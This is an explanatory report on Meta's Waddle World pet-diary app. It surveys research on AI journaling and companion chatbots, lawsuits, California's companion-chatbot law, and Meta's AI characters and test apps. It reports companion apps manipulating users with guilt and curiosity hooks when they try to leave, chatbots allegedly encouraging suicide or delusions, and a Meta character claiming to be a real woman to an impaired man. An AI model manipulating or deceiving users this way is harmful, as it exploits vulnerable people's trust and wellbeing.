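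A 2025 randomised trial by Soh and colleagues did include a proper comparison. They asked young adults to reflect on their careers over four days, either in conversation with the GPT-4o agent described above or by answering nearly identical questions in a plain online form. They ran it first with 165 students and then with 277 people from across the United States, 224 of whom finished.

The differences in the larger group were all small. People who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans than those who had filled in the form, and had more doubts. Their sense of purpose was lower, and their daily mood had improved less. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more options.

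Both groups wrote about 1,400 words each, so the agent's users had not simply put in less work. Soh and colleagues suggest that people feel more ownership of thoughts they work out alone. Nepal and colleagues examined the conversations and found that the agent kept pressing people to choose, which may also be a cause. The people it pressed most had the most doubts at the end, while its constant praise had no measurable connection with the results. But this part of the analysis covered 107 people and was not an experiment, so the agent may have asked some people more questions because they were already unsure.

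A diary pet has little reason to demand decisions, so that problem may not arise in Waddle World. The question of ownership is more relevant, because Waddle World's pet does the summing up, whereas the agent asked people in the larger group to sum up their own reflections. The agent wrote the summaries for the students in the first group, where the differences were not significant, so the trial doesn't show that handing over the summary does harm.

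Another study, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), compared 334 people who chatted with an AI about set topics with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. Those who chatted were happier afterwards on nine of the twelve topics, and the advantage was largest for unpleasant ones such as guilt and depression. The first messages in the chats were similar to the journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the chatbot's replies made the difference.

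The journal in this study was a weak comparison, however, because people spent about a minute on each topic and wrote 12 words on average, whereas each chat lasted around five minutes. The researchers also measured happiness immediately afterwards, which may not show whether a diary helps over the next six months. Pennebaker and Beall's experiment would have failed by that measure, because the students who felt worst after writing were the ones who later made fewer visits to the health centre than expected.

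Longer trials are rarer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish among American college students. In the app, an AI companion called Sunnie chats with users and suggests exercises. By the sixth week, students with the app had more positive feelings than the control group (*d* = 0.33, meaning that a randomly chosen student with the app would score higher than a randomly chosen control student about 59 times in 100), but their negative feelings were no different. Research on positive writing shows a similar pattern. However, Flourish offers much more than a diary, and the researchers declared ties to the company.

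Other recent studies tested whether AI can influence what people write or do. In *Actor's Note* (2026), actors keeping journals for their characters started writing sooner and used more emotional words when an AI asked them questions than when they wrote freely. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026) found that suggestions from an AI journal influenced some behaviours but not others, even when people intended to change. None of these trials tested a diary written by a fictional character, so the evidence on Waddle World's central feature is indirect.

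### What changes when the pet writes the page

The clearest advantage of an AI diary is that it takes less effort. Many people who would like to keep a diary give up because they are tired in the evening or don't know how to begin. Talking for two minutes is easier than filling a page. In *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026), nearly everyone who tried a voice journal liked it, and some compared it to talking to a friend, but 60 per cent had trouble finding a private place to record. Waddle World's users can probably type instead, which would help anyone who shares a bedroom.

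But the effort of writing may be part of what makes it useful. Smyth et al. describe earlier research in which the people who benefited used few words about causes and insights at first and many by the last day. They seemed to be building a story out of what had happened to them. This evidence was correlational, and people who were recovering anyway may have told better stories. If building the story does help, an owner who gets a finished story from the pet does less of the work that helps.

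Invented details are another problem. The user in the example would immediately notice the mistaken piano in the drawing, but the mistake would be harder to spot a year later, especially if the page is the only record of that day. Ordinary diaries also contain errors, but these usually reflect what the writer believed at the time. The pet may have drawn a piano only because pianos are often associated with the word "recital".

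The model may also soften bad events. It could easily turn "She said it was fine" into "Ana wasn't sad at all", which is more comfortable but possibly false. In the study by Heffner and colleagues, the chatbot was more positive than the person in 90 per cent of cases, and on unpleasant topics people's own messages became more positive as the conversation went on. Nepal and colleagues reported that DiaryMate's users adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. Meta promises that its pet will be happy, so the pet is likely to put a positive slant on events too.

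Some softening could be welcome. People who go over their failures every night might benefit from a virtual pet that also notices a good lunch. But softening becomes a problem when someone needs an accurate diary. A user rereading six months of entries to decide whether a job is making them miserable, or to show a doctor how their mood had changed, would find charming pages about a brave human and their changing shifts.

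It is also unclear whose diary it is. In Pennebaker and Beall's experiment, words like "I" and "we" made up about 11 per cent of the essays by students who wrote only about their feelings, compared with about 2 per cent in the control group. On Waddle World's pages, "I" is presumably the pet, and the user appears as someone the pet knows. Reading about a bad day from the pet's point of view might make it easier for users to think about, but it might also make the day feel like someone else's. This would be less of a concern if users could still read their own words.

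The app could solve much of this simply by keeping the user's original account next to the page. The pet could then be as whimsical as Meta likes, and the user would still have a reliable record. The reports don't mention whether Waddle World shows people what they originally said.

### Whether the benefits of writing carry over to a pet

The benefits may not depend on writing. Researchers have also asked people to talk about painful experiences, and found improvements in mental and physical health similar to those from writing. If telling the story helps by itself, Waddle World's users have already done the helpful part before the pet writes its page.

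However, a listener can make people less willing to open up. In an early experiment on talking about trauma, some people spoke alone into a tape recorder while others spoke to a silent "confessor" behind a curtain, whose presence inhibited them. A cartoon animal is probably less intimidating, and people confided in Eliza, a much simpler program. But users may still hold back if they wonder who else can read their entries.

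The subject matter is a bigger difference. Most of the students in Pennebaker and Beall's experiment wrote about painful events in their lives, and more than a quarter of those essays dealt with the death of a relative, a close friend or a pet. The group that seemed to benefit described both the events and their feelings about them. Waddle World asks users about their day, and nothing in Meta's description pressures them to stay long or go into depth. Most entries will probably cover ordinary events, such as lunch, rather than painful ones. If a user did tell the pet about something terrible, the cheerful tone that suits a story about a missed bus might be quite wrong.

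Expressive writing has only a small average effect, even when done as the researchers intended. A lighter version, with software doing the writing, would probably not have a larger effect on health. More plausible benefits are a brief lift in mood, given the results of Heffner and colleagues and the Flourish trial, and the pleasure of having a record of one's days.

Meta could test this fairly easily by randomly giving new users one of three versions of the app, in which the pet writes the page, the pet listens and saves the user's own words, or the user writes in a plain journal with no pet. To be useful, the test would have to measure users after several weeks, not just at the end of a chat, and include people who had stopped using the app. If the first two groups did equally well, the pet's writing would be a pleasant extra. If people who kept their own words did better, Meta would have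 a good reason to let the pet write less.

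## AI companions, their effects and the law, 2023 to 2026

The closest evidence on how regular use of Waddle World might affect people comes from research on AI companions. The best-known companions are Character.AI and Replika, which gives each user one AI friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT.

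### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested whether people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
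| Talking to an AI chatbot (54 people) | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person (46) | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube (37) | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing (58) | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a person, but that person was a stranger in the same paid study rather than a friend. The groups were also small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. The results held when the researchers included them.

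In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. After every ten messages from the user, the software summarised what it had learned and kept the summary for later conversations. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that, which suggests that most of the relief wore off before the next conversation. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, even in the group without a chatbot, so the companion probably didn't cause the gradual decline.

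The researchers then compared three chatbots that used the same model with different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. People also felt more "heard" by the companion, which they rated 70.6 out of 100, than by the assistant, which they rated 24.9. If feeling heard is what reduces loneliness, a pet that writes a page about its owner's day might provide some of the same relief.

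*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did. In another study it describes, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day worked better than texting a companion, although the people in the human group had first met briefly in person.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. One personal prompt asked for help reflecting on what the user was most grateful for, which would also suit a diary.

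Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. By the end, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

Heavier users ended the month lonelier than lighter users who had started out equally lonely. They also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. But people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this part of the study was not an experiment. A bad month might lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to become lonelier.

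The results on voice are relevant because, as Langerman reports, Meta recommends speaking to the pet. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages shrank with heavier use. Voice also led to longer conversations, with people spending 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

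The trial by Kirk and colleagues was larger and varied the chatbot's friendliness directly, using a steering vector, a numerical adjustment inside a language model that makes it warmer or colder by a chosen amount. The warmest of the five versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants a version, with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

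At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People with a warm version also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sign of attachment grew stronger over the month. Twenty-three per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

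Immediately after a conversation, warm versions also improved people's mood more, but this benefit faded, and after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics. That is unfavourable for apps built around personal conversations, but the gap was only 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Because everyone in the trial talked to an AI, the trial is much better evidence on the effect of warmth than on whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

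Two other trials found little overall effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot did not significantly change people's social health or relationships compared with the games. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that students given the Flourish app became slightly less lonely than the control group, though the app's exercises may have contributed as much as its companion.

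### Why relief and loneliness can go together

Studies of longer use are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the app heavily, for company, or to share personal matters tended to have lower well-being, which the study attributes largely to spending less time with other people in person. But the study measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so the unhappiness may have come first and led people to withdraw from their friends. Nearly two thirds of the original group also did not take part in the second survey.

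*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation. People who felt less connected to others also went on to use chatbots more. But the isolation result came from a single survey question, and chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn advise caution because their analysis was exploratory.

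These findings are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, who measured how people felt minutes after a conversation. A companion could help in every conversation and still leave someone lonelier after a year if it replaced contact with other people. For example, a lonely woman who talks to a companion instead of phoning her sister may feel better that evening, as she probably would have after the call, but the call might also have led to the sisters having lunch on Sunday.

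The same link could appear even if companions did no harm, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Researchers can reduce this problem by accounting for how lonely people were at the start of a survey, but they can't remove it, because people's lives change during the year.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that lonely people's greater use of AI does not fully explain the link between AI use and loneliness. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment's restrictions ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are small, and giving up AI had no significant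 effect on mood or general well-being.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not company. Some said that during the ban they asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally ask the chatbot for, such as recipes. AI may therefore replace human contact even when people don't use it for company. However, the participants knew they were giving something up and may have made an effort to see people. More of the one-day group also dropped out, 26 per cent against 14 per cent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

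The short-term relief is fairly well established. Long-term harm from heavy use is plausible but less certain. It probably depends on what users would otherwise have done with the time, and may also depend on who they are. People with few social contacts are the most likely to want a companion, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among those who sought emotional support from one.

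### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users try to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, they had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative.

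| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by suggesting that the companion would be hurt. The audit doesn't show that the companies planned this. A language model playing a devoted friend might produce clingy replies without being instructed to, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. But the result for Flourish, a well-being app, shows that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

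The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|
| A calm goodbye | 16 seconds |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds |
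| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds |

The most effective reply kept people about six times as long as a calm goodbye, but that was only 82 extra seconds. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra activity, while enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A later experiment found that these tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company using them could lose users in the long run.

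Meta, by contrast, promises a pet that lets users come and go as they please. If the app works that way, it should avoid the guilt in most of the replies above. But the promise doesn't rule out appeals to curiosity, which were the most effective tactic. When a user says goodbye, the pet could cheerfully mention that it has nearly finished a drawing, and the user might wait to see it. That would be harmless once, but less so at every goodbye.

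Someone in the Philippines could repeat the audit on Waddle World, but they would have to watch the animation as well as read the text, because a pixel animal can look miserable without any words. They should also test what happens when a user closes the app without saying goodbye, since only 11.5 per cent of real Flourish conversations over a year included a goodbye. In Waddle World, any pressure on users who leave this way would have to come later, through notifications or the pet's mood at the next visit.

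### The lawsuits and Waddle World's age limit

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters, and that the character had sexual conversations with him and failed to get him help. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

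Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, most concerning adults. The suits alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions.

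Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

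Reporters have inferred that these cases are the reason for Waddle World's adults-only rule, but Meta has not said so. The rule would be only a partial defence. If it keeps minors out, it reduces the risk of a case like Garcia's, but several of the suits against OpenAI concern adults. For adult users, the pet's behaviour matters more than the age label. Punto Informatico suggests that Meta is also trying to avoid building another artificial friend that people talk to for hours. Avoiding that would address more of the complaints.

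### Whether "not a chatbot" would matter under California law

California's SB 243 was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not currently apply to Waddle World because Meta doesn't offer the app in California. Its definition of a companion chatbot is still useful for testing Meta's wording, because it depends on what a product can do, whatever the company calls it.

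| Part of the definition | What is known of Waddle World | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that people use in ordinary language | Users speak or type to the pet | Met |
| It gives adaptive, human-like responses | The pet turns what each user says into a page | Probably met, though Meta could argue that a pet's replies are not human-like |
| It can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations | The pet listens, gets to know its owner and reportedly remembers conversations | Arguable, but more likely met than not |

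The law exempts a video game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects. Waddle World's pet lives in a 16-bit world with word games, but the app also invites people to talk about their day, which is unrelated to the games and will sometimes involve their mental health. The exemption probably doesn't apply unless Meta has restricted the pet far more than its description suggests.

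Another exemption covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Waddle World is unlikely to qualify, because Meta has written that the app is neither an assistant nor a productivity tool. Based on the published facts, the app would probably count as a companion chatbot in California, although a court might decide otherwise after seeing how it works.

Some of the resulting duties would be easy to meet. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake the AI for a human, which is unlikely with a pixel animal. For users it knows are minors, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. These rules would have little effect on an adults-only app that people use for a few minutes at a time.

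The more demanding duty is to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals and procedures to the state each year. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. People may well mention despair in a diary, so this duty would matter for Waddle World even if its pet were nothing like a human friend.

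New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. Its definition of an AI companion depends on whether the software remembers users, asks unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. Waddle World seems to remember users and keep up such conversations. Whether it asks about emotions is unclear, since a pet that only asks "What happened today?" might not meet that test.

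Federal regulators have so far mainly gathered information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. It predates Waddle World's discovery by more than a year, but its questions about money and personal information would also apply to the pet.

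### How much of this applies to a cartoon animal

This research is relevant to Waddle World even though visits to the app are short. People in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked for five to ten minutes each weekday, both within Meta's "two minutes or twenty". Some participants became attached within a month at that level of use. But a few minutes with a pet are unlikely to resemble the intensive Character.AI use that Zhang and colleagues linked to lower well-being.

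The pet's appearance is a bigger difference. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, and users may be less likely to see a small pixel animal that way. De Freitas and colleagues, who studied loneliness, also cite reviews in which robot pets and animal therapy did not significantly reduce it, although some studies of older adults were more promising. Those robots could not discuss their owner's day, so a talking pet may help more than the reviews suggest. Users could also still become attached to a less human companion. Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to moderately warm versions of the AI, and a friendly pet that does not claim to be a person could easily fall in that range.

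Caring for the pet might even increase dependence. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet. Those users got that impression from conversation, whereas a virtual pet is designed to have needs. Meta's relaxed approach to visits may prevent the worst of this, but we can't tell from the companion trials, because none included a character that users had to feed.

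The pet's memory may matter less than its prominence in the publicity suggests. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the AI access to earlier conversations made it seem slightly more like a friend but had no detectable effect on how much people liked it or on their well-being. A diary app might be different because users can see what it has kept.

Most of these studies also paid American or British adults to take part, and people who choose a pet app in the Philippines may respond differently. Someone who lives with a large family might use the app for fun, while someone working night shifts far from home might come to rely on it.

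A two-minute visit can't take much time away from other people, but it could replace a particular conversation. People keep in touch partly by telling each other about their day, and a user who has already told the pet about a missed bus may never mention it to a flatmate. But a funny page with a drawing of the bus is easy to show to a flatmate, and might start a conversation that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

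## Meta's AI characters and test apps, 2023 to 2026

Meta had been giving AI systems names, faces and personalities for three years before reporters noticed Waddle World. Meta's best-known characters looked like people, and some caused the company serious trouble. Waddle World is also one of a series of small apps Meta released in 2026, several without an announcement.

### From celebrity faces to characters anyone can make

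In September 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters that people could message on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. A language model generated the characters' messages. Some characters had a celebrity's face but a different name. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, a kind of older sister, and Tom Brady as Bru, who argued about sport.

Meta withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launching them, saying mainly that it had learned from them. The idea may have been confusing. Kendall Jenner's face was used for Billie, a character who gave sisterly advice, so users couldn't talk to Jenner herself, and those who wanted advice had no particular need for her face.

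AI Studio, which Meta opened in the United States in July 2024, lets people make their own characters by choosing a name, picture and personality. Influencers can also make an AI version of themselves to answer followers' messages. Meta's staff could have checked 28 characters individually, but not every character the public made, so the company came to depend on general rules about what its chatbots could say.

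Around the start of 2025, users found that a few of Meta's own characters from 2023 still had profiles on Instagram and Facebook. They objected, especially to Liv, which Meta had presented as a Black queer mother. Meta soon deleted the profiles.

### The Reuters report and the limits on teenagers

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's general rules for chatbots, taken from an internal document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe sexual acts to a child during role play. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

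Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted enforcing its policies inconsistently. The report was damaging because it concerned written rules on what Meta's staff should accept. Meta couldn't blame those rules on the unpredictability of language models, as a company usually can with a chatbot's bad reply.

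In a second story that day, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man cognitively impaired by a stroke, had been chatting with "Big sis Billie", a later version of Jenner's character. The chatbot told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet it and died of his injuries.

People are unlikely to mistake Waddle World's pixel animal for a person or try to meet it, which may be the clearest safety advantage of a cartoon pet. An age limit would not have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult.

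Later in August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off their children's private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all the characters until a new version was ready, but would let them keep using Meta AI, its general assistant.

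Meta's own record is at least as good an explanation for Waddle World's adults-only rule as the lawsuits against other companies. Meta had just shut teenagers out of its existing characters, so it would have been awkward to explain opening a new one to them.

### The small apps around Waddle World

Most of Meta's recent test apps use AI to make something, but they otherwise have little in common. The table covers the ones closest in time to Waddle World.

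| App | What people do with it | First reported | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibes | Make and watch short AI videos | 2025 | Still running in 2026 |
| Pocket | Make small games by describing them | Around the start of July 2026, in Brazil | Available in the United States by August |
| Waddle World | Raise a pet that writes a diary | 27 October 2026, in the Philippines | No wider release reported |
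| Style Sketch | Try on clothes virtually | October 2026, in Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand | No wider release reported |
| IRL | Find local events | 1 December 2026, as a listing in the App Store | Not yet released |

Vibes began as a feed inside the Meta AI app, and Engadget dismissed it as a place for "AI slop". In 2026, iPhone in Canada's *Meta Developing 'Pocket' App for Vibe Coding Games* listed it among the AI apps Meta had been investing in heavily.

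Pocket is the clearest success, at least in expanding beyond its first country. Users describe a small game or toy, called a gizmo, and the app builds it. Gizmos can respond to touch and tilt, and other people can alter them and publish their own versions. The idea came from Gizmo, an app by a New York start-up whose team Meta hired in March 2026. According to mobilegamer.biz's *Meta quietly soft launches Pocket*, people had installed Gizmo almost 700,000 times, with 55 per cent of installations in the United States.

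Meta therefore had good reason to think Americans would try such an app, but it still started in Brazil. Gizmo remained available during the trial and later closed, which Engadget attributes to the loss of Gizmo's team. Pocket's spread is weak evidence of Waddle World's chances, since no earlier app is known to have tested the pet diary for Meta in the same way.

Moon (2026) reported on Style Sketch in *Meta quietly launches an AI fashion app for virtually trying on clothes*, two days after her article on Waddle World. The two apps are available in different countries in the same region.

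IRL, short for "in real life", is an events app that Hutchinson counts as Meta's twelfth app of the year, although it had not yet been released. It will collect announcements of concerts, markets and trivia nights, mostly from Facebook and Instagram, and show users which ones interest their friends. The App Store gives a release date of 27 April 2027, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta's 'IRL' makes Facebook events a dedicated app* (2026). The German site mobiFlip, in *Nach Facebook und Instagram* (2026), wonders whether such a distant date is a mistake.

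Meta may have other experiments that never reach a store. GadgetMatch's *Meta is reportedly experimenting on a gambling app* describes Arena, in which users would bet virtual points on future events. Meta has many projects running at once. It releases an app a month and probably expects to close most of them, so Waddle World's existence is weak evidence of how much Meta values it.

### Muse and the Muse Charm

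Meta has put far more publicity behind Muse. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) explains that the Muse models are the first family from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research group that Alexandr Wang leads. The Muse agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta says it can research a subject, track prices and sort out scheduling in the background, then report the results. Users choose its name, look and voice.

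Meta's *Save the Date*, an invitation to its 2026 Connect conference, describes its Muse Spark model as the first in a series "purpose-built for our products". This makes it more likely that a Muse model writes Waddle World's pages, though Meta has not confirmed that one does.

The agent came out a few weeks before the conference. *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push* (Sunil, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads in the United States and Canada in the agent's first 12 days, but gives 1.8 million for the same 12 days when comparing Muse with ChatGPT. One of the figures may cover fewer places or be wrong. Meta says more than 10 million people now use Muse each month.

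Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, showed the Muse Charm, a gadget for talking to the Muse AI agent without a phone, at Connect in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated 'Charm' Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, compares its appearance to a Tamagotchi's. Meta's new design lab, led by the former Apple designer Alan Dye, developed the device with the company's superintelligence group.

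The Charm is roughly the size and shape of a stopwatch and costs $299. Its main parts and functions are:

- a 2-inch OLED touchscreen that displays the Muse character
- a microphone and speaker, since voice is the main way to control it
- a 5-megapixel camera on the front and a 9-megapixel one on the back
- a side button that activates the agent, and a fingerprint sensor that unlocks the device
- Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a 5G connection through the American carrier Verizon, free for the first 12 months
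- a battery that lasts up to 24 hours

In September Zuckerberg said Meta planned to have the Charm ready to ship in time for the holidays, and Meta met that schedule. *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that orders opened on 1 December, with a launch date of 3 December. On the 3rd, Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) announced that people could buy it through Muse or at Meta Lab stores. It hasn't been on sale long enough for anyone to know how well it is selling.

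Earlier AI wearables have done badly. Sunil notes that the Humane AI Pin and the Friend pin are both off the market. Phones and smart glasses can already do much of what the Charm does, and Zuckerberg has not explained what sets it apart. Meta may want the device partly to depend less on Apple and other companies that control the app stores.

### Whether Waddle World is a trial for such a device

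The speculation that Waddle World is a trial run for the Charm is based on real similarities between the two. Engadget calls both "Tamagotchi-like", in Moon's article on the app and in Bell (2026), *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*. Both show a small character on a screen, and Meta encourages people to speak to both. A pixel animal that needs two minutes of attention would suit a 2-inch display. The Charm would benefit from something that distinguishes it from the failed pins, and a pet that people are fond of might do that.

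No source directly connects Waddle World to the Charm, and the app is unlikely to have been a trial for the present version of the device. Meta showed the finished Charm a month before Navarra's post about the app. Even if the app had been in app stores since the summer, Meta would have settled the Charm's screen, buttons and cameras too early for the app's results to affect them much.

The countries also differ, since the Charm's phone connection comes from a carrier in the United States and Waddle World is available only in the Philippines. If Meta wanted to know whether Americans would carry a talking pet around, it would learn more by testing one in the United States.

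The two characters also have nearly opposite purposes. Muse makes bookings, does research and sends reminders, whereas Meta insists that its pet is not an assistant. The shared style may just come from nostalgia for the 1990s, or from the similar tastes of designers at one company.

A weaker version of the theory is harder to rule out. Meta could add a pet to the Charm later through a software update, or build a cheaper device around one. It could then use what it learns in the Philippines about how long people stay interested in a small talking character. Better evidence would be a mention of the Charm in Waddle World's code, which developers such as Paluzzi could look for, or a job advertisement that covers both products. For now, the simpler explanation is that Waddle World is a separate experiment that happens to look similar.

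### How a limited launch works

Apple and Google let developers choose which countries an app is available in. An account registered elsewhere can't download it, even if the listing is public. When Pocket first appeared, Engadget tried about six phone models on its Google accounts and couldn't get the app on any of them. A Meta help page said only that Pocket was "not yet available everywhere".

This kind of test attracts little attention, but it isn't secret, because the listings are public. It limits the damage if the app crashes, costs too much to run or embarrasses the company, and lets the developers make changes before most people have formed an opinion of it.

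Meta has not disclosed what it is measuring in Waddle World. Companies running such tests usually look at figures like these:

| Measure | What it could tell Meta about the pet | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retention, the share of new users who open the app again 1, 7 or 30 days after installing it | Whether people stay interested once the novelty wears off | Frequent notifications can raise it without making anyone like the app more |
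| What people do in each visit | Whether they come for the diary, the animal or the word games | People may open the diary and say almost nothing |
| Cost per user | Whether Meta can afford to keep the app free | The cost of running AI models changes quickly |
| Crashes and complaints | Whether the app mishears people or writes upsetting pages | Many unhappy users leave without complaining |

Retention is usually the most closely watched of these, and it is in some tension with Meta's statement that it doesn't want to form habits through the app. A company can promise not to use streaks and still judge its product by how many people return each day. Meta could also judge the app by something else, such as whether people enjoy rereading their pages, though it would have to ask them to find out.

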